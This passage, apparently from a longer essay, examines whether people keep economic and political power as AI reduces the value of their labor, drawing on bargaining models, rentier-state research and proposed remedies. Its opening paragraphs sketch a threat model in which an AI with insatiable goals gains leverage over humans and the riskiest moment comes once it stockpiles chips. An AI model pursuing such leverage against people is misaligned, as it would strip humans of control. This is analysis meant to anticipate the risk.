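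Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will need people less and bargain better, and that people will have more to lose from a conflict and be able to do less damage relative to the AI's output. All four assumptions seem plausible, but they could fail. For example, if new tasks that only people can do kept appearing, the AI's independence might never reach 80 percent.

Another assumption is that the AI's goals are insatiable. Once people have no leverage, only an AI that cares about them will leave them as well off as before, and it has to care more if its goals are insatiable. Suppose people need 20 percent of resources, and the AI can produce 10 units of whatever it wants from the full stock. It has to put at least 76 percent of the weight in its decisions on people's well-being. If it can produce 1,000 units, the figure is 99.7 percent, because leaving resources to people now means giving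 up far more of what it wants. The exact percentages depend on how one measures the two sides' goals. The AI would not have to care nearly so much if its goals were easy to satisfy, or if resources in human hands became more productive as fast as the AI became more capable.

The model also uses a single number for the AI's independence, but the real figure depends on how long people stop working. Without chip specialists, the AI could produce nearly everything for a month, but far less after ten years, as old chips failed. Stocks of chips and spare parts would therefore weaken people's position even if AI became no better at any task. The most dangerous time for people could come before robots can do all the essential work, once the AI has enough stocks to last until it builds robots that can.

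## Would people keep political power if their labor mattered little?

People could lose political power even if governments and companies keep control of AI. For now, voters and courts can force them to take people's interests into account, but pessimists doubt that this would last once governments and companies no longer needed most people's work.

### Why governments might need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people influence the state deliberately, by voting and protesting, and also because the state needs them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted a skilled workforce and a willing army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or let someone else overthrow the regime.

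AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens without anyone planning it. AI companies would pay most of the taxes, surveillance systems and autonomous weapons would do much of the work of police and soldiers, and politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. A country that refused to automate might fall behind its rivals. Elections could continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring what voters wanted.

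Redistribution might not preserve people's political power. Governments now depend on their citizens for taxes. If a government instead taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would give the state economic leverage over the people it was trying to protect.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare income from AI to income from oil. Rentier states, which live mainly off a resource, earn little extra by educating their citizens or helping them start businesses. Corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in OECD countries in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenues start to look like those of rentier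 states.

Some writers expect AI to weaken people's political power more than oil does. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and its rulers know that oil will lose its value one day, which is partly why Saudi Arabia is trying to build up other industries. In an economy run on AI, rulers would not need people for those jobs and would have no reason to expect AI to lose its value.

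Not everyone considers this likely. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions after AGI as a tail risk, unlikely but very damaging. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

### Did people win the vote because they could revolt?

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people, who would then tax them, because they feared revolution. Welfare payments might have calmed people for a while, but nobody could trust the elite to keep paying once the danger had passed. The vote solved this commitment problem by letting poorer people set taxes themselves. People would face the same problem with an AI that was growing stronger.

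A hypothetical example based on their formulas shows when the elite has to go this far. A poor household earns 10 a year. It would have 14 if voters could set the highest tax the economy can bear, and 12 after a revolution, which destroys much of the country's wealth. The table shows what each option is worth to the household as a steady yearly income, at a moment when people are able to revolt. Payments are as generous as possible but stop whenever the threat of revolt ends, and people value each year's income 10 percent less than the previous year's.

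| How often people can threaten revolt | Payments without the vote | Revolution | The vote | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 10 | 10.8 | 12 | 14 | Extends the vote |
| 7 years in 10 | 12.9 | 12 | 14 | Makes payments |

If people can rarely threaten revolt, they know the elite's payments to them will soon stop, so only the vote will satisfy them. If they can threaten revolt most of the time, the elite has to keep paying and can hold on to power by doing so. Acemoglu and Robinson use this argument to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, got a welfare state long before it got full democracy.

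The British evidence fits well with the theory that governments extended the vote to prevent revolution. When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Crowds rioted in Hyde Park in 1866, and the following year Parliament expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that English constituencies near the rural riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect supporters of reform. The Conservatives lost the first election after their 1867 reform, which is evidence against the rival theory that parties extended the vote to win new supporters. Acemoglu and Robinson consider the American evidence more mixed, and they think British women got the vote mainly because social values changed.

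On this account, men without property gained political power because they could revolt. People don't need jobs to revolt, so they wouldn't necessarily lose their power if they lost their work. But automated police and soldiers could make revolt hopeless. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away again. In the example, with nine poor households for every rich one, democracy costs each rich household 36 of its yearly income of 210, so the rich would have a good reason to end democracy if they could do it safely.

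### Coal miners and oil workers

*Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) gives work a larger role. By the late 1800s, industrial countries ran on coal that passed through a few mines, railways and ports, and workers at these chokepoints could halt much of the economy. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as workers in major industries generally. After a wave of miners' strikes in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II abandoned Bismarck's hard line and supported labor reforms. Mitchell argues that such pressure helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept universal suffrage and the welfare state.

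Oil gave workers fewer opportunities to disrupt the energy supply. Underground pressure brings oil to the surface, so it takes fewer workers than coal to produce the same amount of energy, and they work where managers can see them. Pipelines and tankers also replaced many of the railway workers and stokers who had moved and burned coal. If a strike closed one oil field, companies could send their tankers to another. American officials diverted steel and Marshall Plan money to Middle Eastern oil partly to weaken Europe's coal miners.

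Even control of a chokepoint did not protect workers from a hostile government. In 1948, Iraqi oil workers shut down a pumping station that other stations depended on for fuel. After two weeks, the company surrounded them with machine guns and armored cars and cut off their food. They set out to march to Baghdad, but police trapped them in Fallujah and sent their leaders to prison.

In the AI industry, computing resembles oil because a company can often move it from one data center to another, much as it can reroute a tanker. Advanced chip production resembles coal because a company can't quickly find another supplier.

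Mitchell's account is better at explaining how people won political power than how they kept it. Western Europeans did not lose the vote when oil replaced coal. But their economies still needed teachers, truck drivers and factory workers, so we cannot infer from this history what would happen if labor in general stopped mattering.

### Does oil income weaken democracy?

If Drago and Laine's comparison is right, oil should already have made countries less democratic. In a 2001 study, Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He reported that oil lowered the score of a country as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale. But countries with oil may differ from others in ways that such a study misses.

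In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, with some records going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. If anything, they became more democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took control of it from foreign companies and started keeping most of the profits. AI's effect on politics may likewise depend less on how much money it makes than on whether the state collects that money.

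Other economists have studied oil discoveries, whose timing is partly luck. Kevin Tsui estimated in 2011 that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after 30 years. Few countries ever find that much. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei found in 2016 that resource windfalls had no effect on political institutions in democracies but made some autocracies more autocratic.

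Oil therefore seems to help autocrats stay in power more than it destroys established democracies. Some evidence suggests that taxation is part of the reason. In 2013 Laura Paler reported an experiment with 1,863 people in an Indonesian district. People prompted to think about paying taxes were more willing to monitor officials and act against the incumbent than people prompted to think about the government's windfall income. But when people learned how the government spent its money, they cared as much about misused windfalls as about misused taxes. Publishing government accounts might therefore replace some of the vigilance that comes from paying taxes.

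The small Gulf monarchies are the closest examples of states that don't need their citizens' labor. Foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work. Citizens get generous benefits but have little say in government, and foreign workers have even less, even though the economy depends on them. Kuwait's parliament was unusually powerful for the region until 2024, when the emir suspended it for up to four years.

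Oil money does not guarantee citizens a comfortable life either. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think oil-rich autocrats share their wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt it would help people after AGI. They argue that AI would make threats easier to detect and suppress, and that a ruler who is generous under pressure can return to repression later.

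### Why Norway escaped

Norway found oil when it already had a stable democracy, honest officials and critical newspapers, and it has saved much of the income in a public fund. Drago and Laine value the fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Autor and Kausik also cite Norway as a counterexample to their worry that democracy will suffer if workers own little of the capital.

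Norwegians also kept working. Roughly 70 percent of the government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on wages and spending. Norway is good evidence that an established democracy can survive a large income from outside the labor market, but much weaker evidence about a country that no longer needs its people's work.

### Power that does not depend on work

People can hold political power without working, as retirees do. About three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with less than half of those under 25, and few politicians dare to cut pensions. One reason may be that working people have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. The owners of AI companies would have no such reason to protect people without jobs.

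Jobless people could still vote, however, and if most voters lived on public payments, a party that promised to abolish those payments would lose badly. The greater danger is that someone would rig the elections, ignore the results or stop holding them. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. That is reassuring, but every country they studied still relied on human workers and soldiers.

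Soldiers and officials may matter more for political power than people who produce goods. Tunisia's president fled in 2011 after the army failed to defend him against protesters. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, but the government found other officers who would. A few refusals are not enough to stop a ruler, but a ruler whose army consists of obedient machines would face none. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine write that scarce bronze let a small warrior elite dominate the battlefield, and they link the later spread of cheap iron weapons to mass armies and less concentrated power. A country that automated its factories but kept human soldiers might well stay freer than one that automated its army but kept human factory workers.

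Tom Davidson of Forethought raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. He finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose control of AI that did what they wanted. He guesses that all of humanity losing power this way is about a tenth as likely as a few people gaining extreme power. He also thinks a gradual process would give people time to understand the problem and respond.

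His argument is convincing about the people at the top but gives little reassurance to anyone who owns nothing. The time to respond might also be less useful than it sounds, since Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of those profits on influencing politics and public opinion. Early wealth doesn't guarantee lasting influence either. They cite England's landed aristocrats, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite their strong starting position.

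### What could replace labor's leverage?

Drago and Laine would prefer to keep people economically useful by building AI that helps them instead of replacing them. They also warn in *The Intelligence Curse* that centralizing control of AI for safety is the most likely way to cause the curse. If people's work loses its value anyway, they will need some other claim on AI's output and someone willing to enforce it.

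The poorer half of American households owns about 1 percent of the country's corporate stock. Under a 2025 law, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born from 2025 through 2028. At a return of 7 percent a year, this would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, far too little to live on. Larger accounts could provide a real income, but they would not necessarily give their owners control over companies, because index fund managers usually vote the shares.

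The safety of shares also depends on courts continuing to recognize them. As in Hanson's argument about robots, small owners would get some protection if big investors relied on the same property law, but less if those investors ran the government.

**Public claims on AI income.** In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that large American companies hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their value each year to a fund that would pay every adult. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and argues that governments should adopt it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but its argument for acting early is reasonable.

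Even a very large fund pays a modest income per person. Norway's guideline is to spend about 3 percent of its fund a year, or roughly $9,000 per person. An American fund of the same size per person would have to hold more than $100 trillion.

Passing the law early is not enough if later politicians can change it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022, and the next year the state supreme court ruled that the dividend has to compete for money in the budget like any other program. Iran began paying most of its citizens a monthly sum in 2010, then left the basic amount unchanged for more than a decade while prices soared, so the payment lost much of its value without being cut. Alaskans could at least vote the governor out, but Iranians had no comparable way to make their rulers raise the payment.

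**Reserving offices for people.** The European Union's AI Act states that people must make final decisions in court. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's government to recognize AI as a legal person. Albania, by contrast, named an AI system, Diella, minister for public procurement in 2025, although the prime minister remained responsible for it.

A law that requires a human official protects very little if the official just approves whatever the AI recommends, like the Cigna doctors who reportedly spent about a second on each case. To have real power, officials need the time, information and job security to say no.

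Requiring human involvement would probably matter most in the military. A Pentagon directive updated in 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. A stricter law could require human soldiers for any operation against a country's own citizens.

Soldiers, unlike shareholders and people who live on a dividend, could help enforce the law that protected their role, because they could refuse to take part in a coup or illegal arrests. But a government could still replace them one unit at a time, giving a plausible military reason each time. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more companies and countries give up by observing a limit, the harder they will try to get around it. An agreement between rival countries would reduce the pressure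 to do so. Each country would also have to adopt its law while it still had enough human soldiers and officials to resist a repeal.
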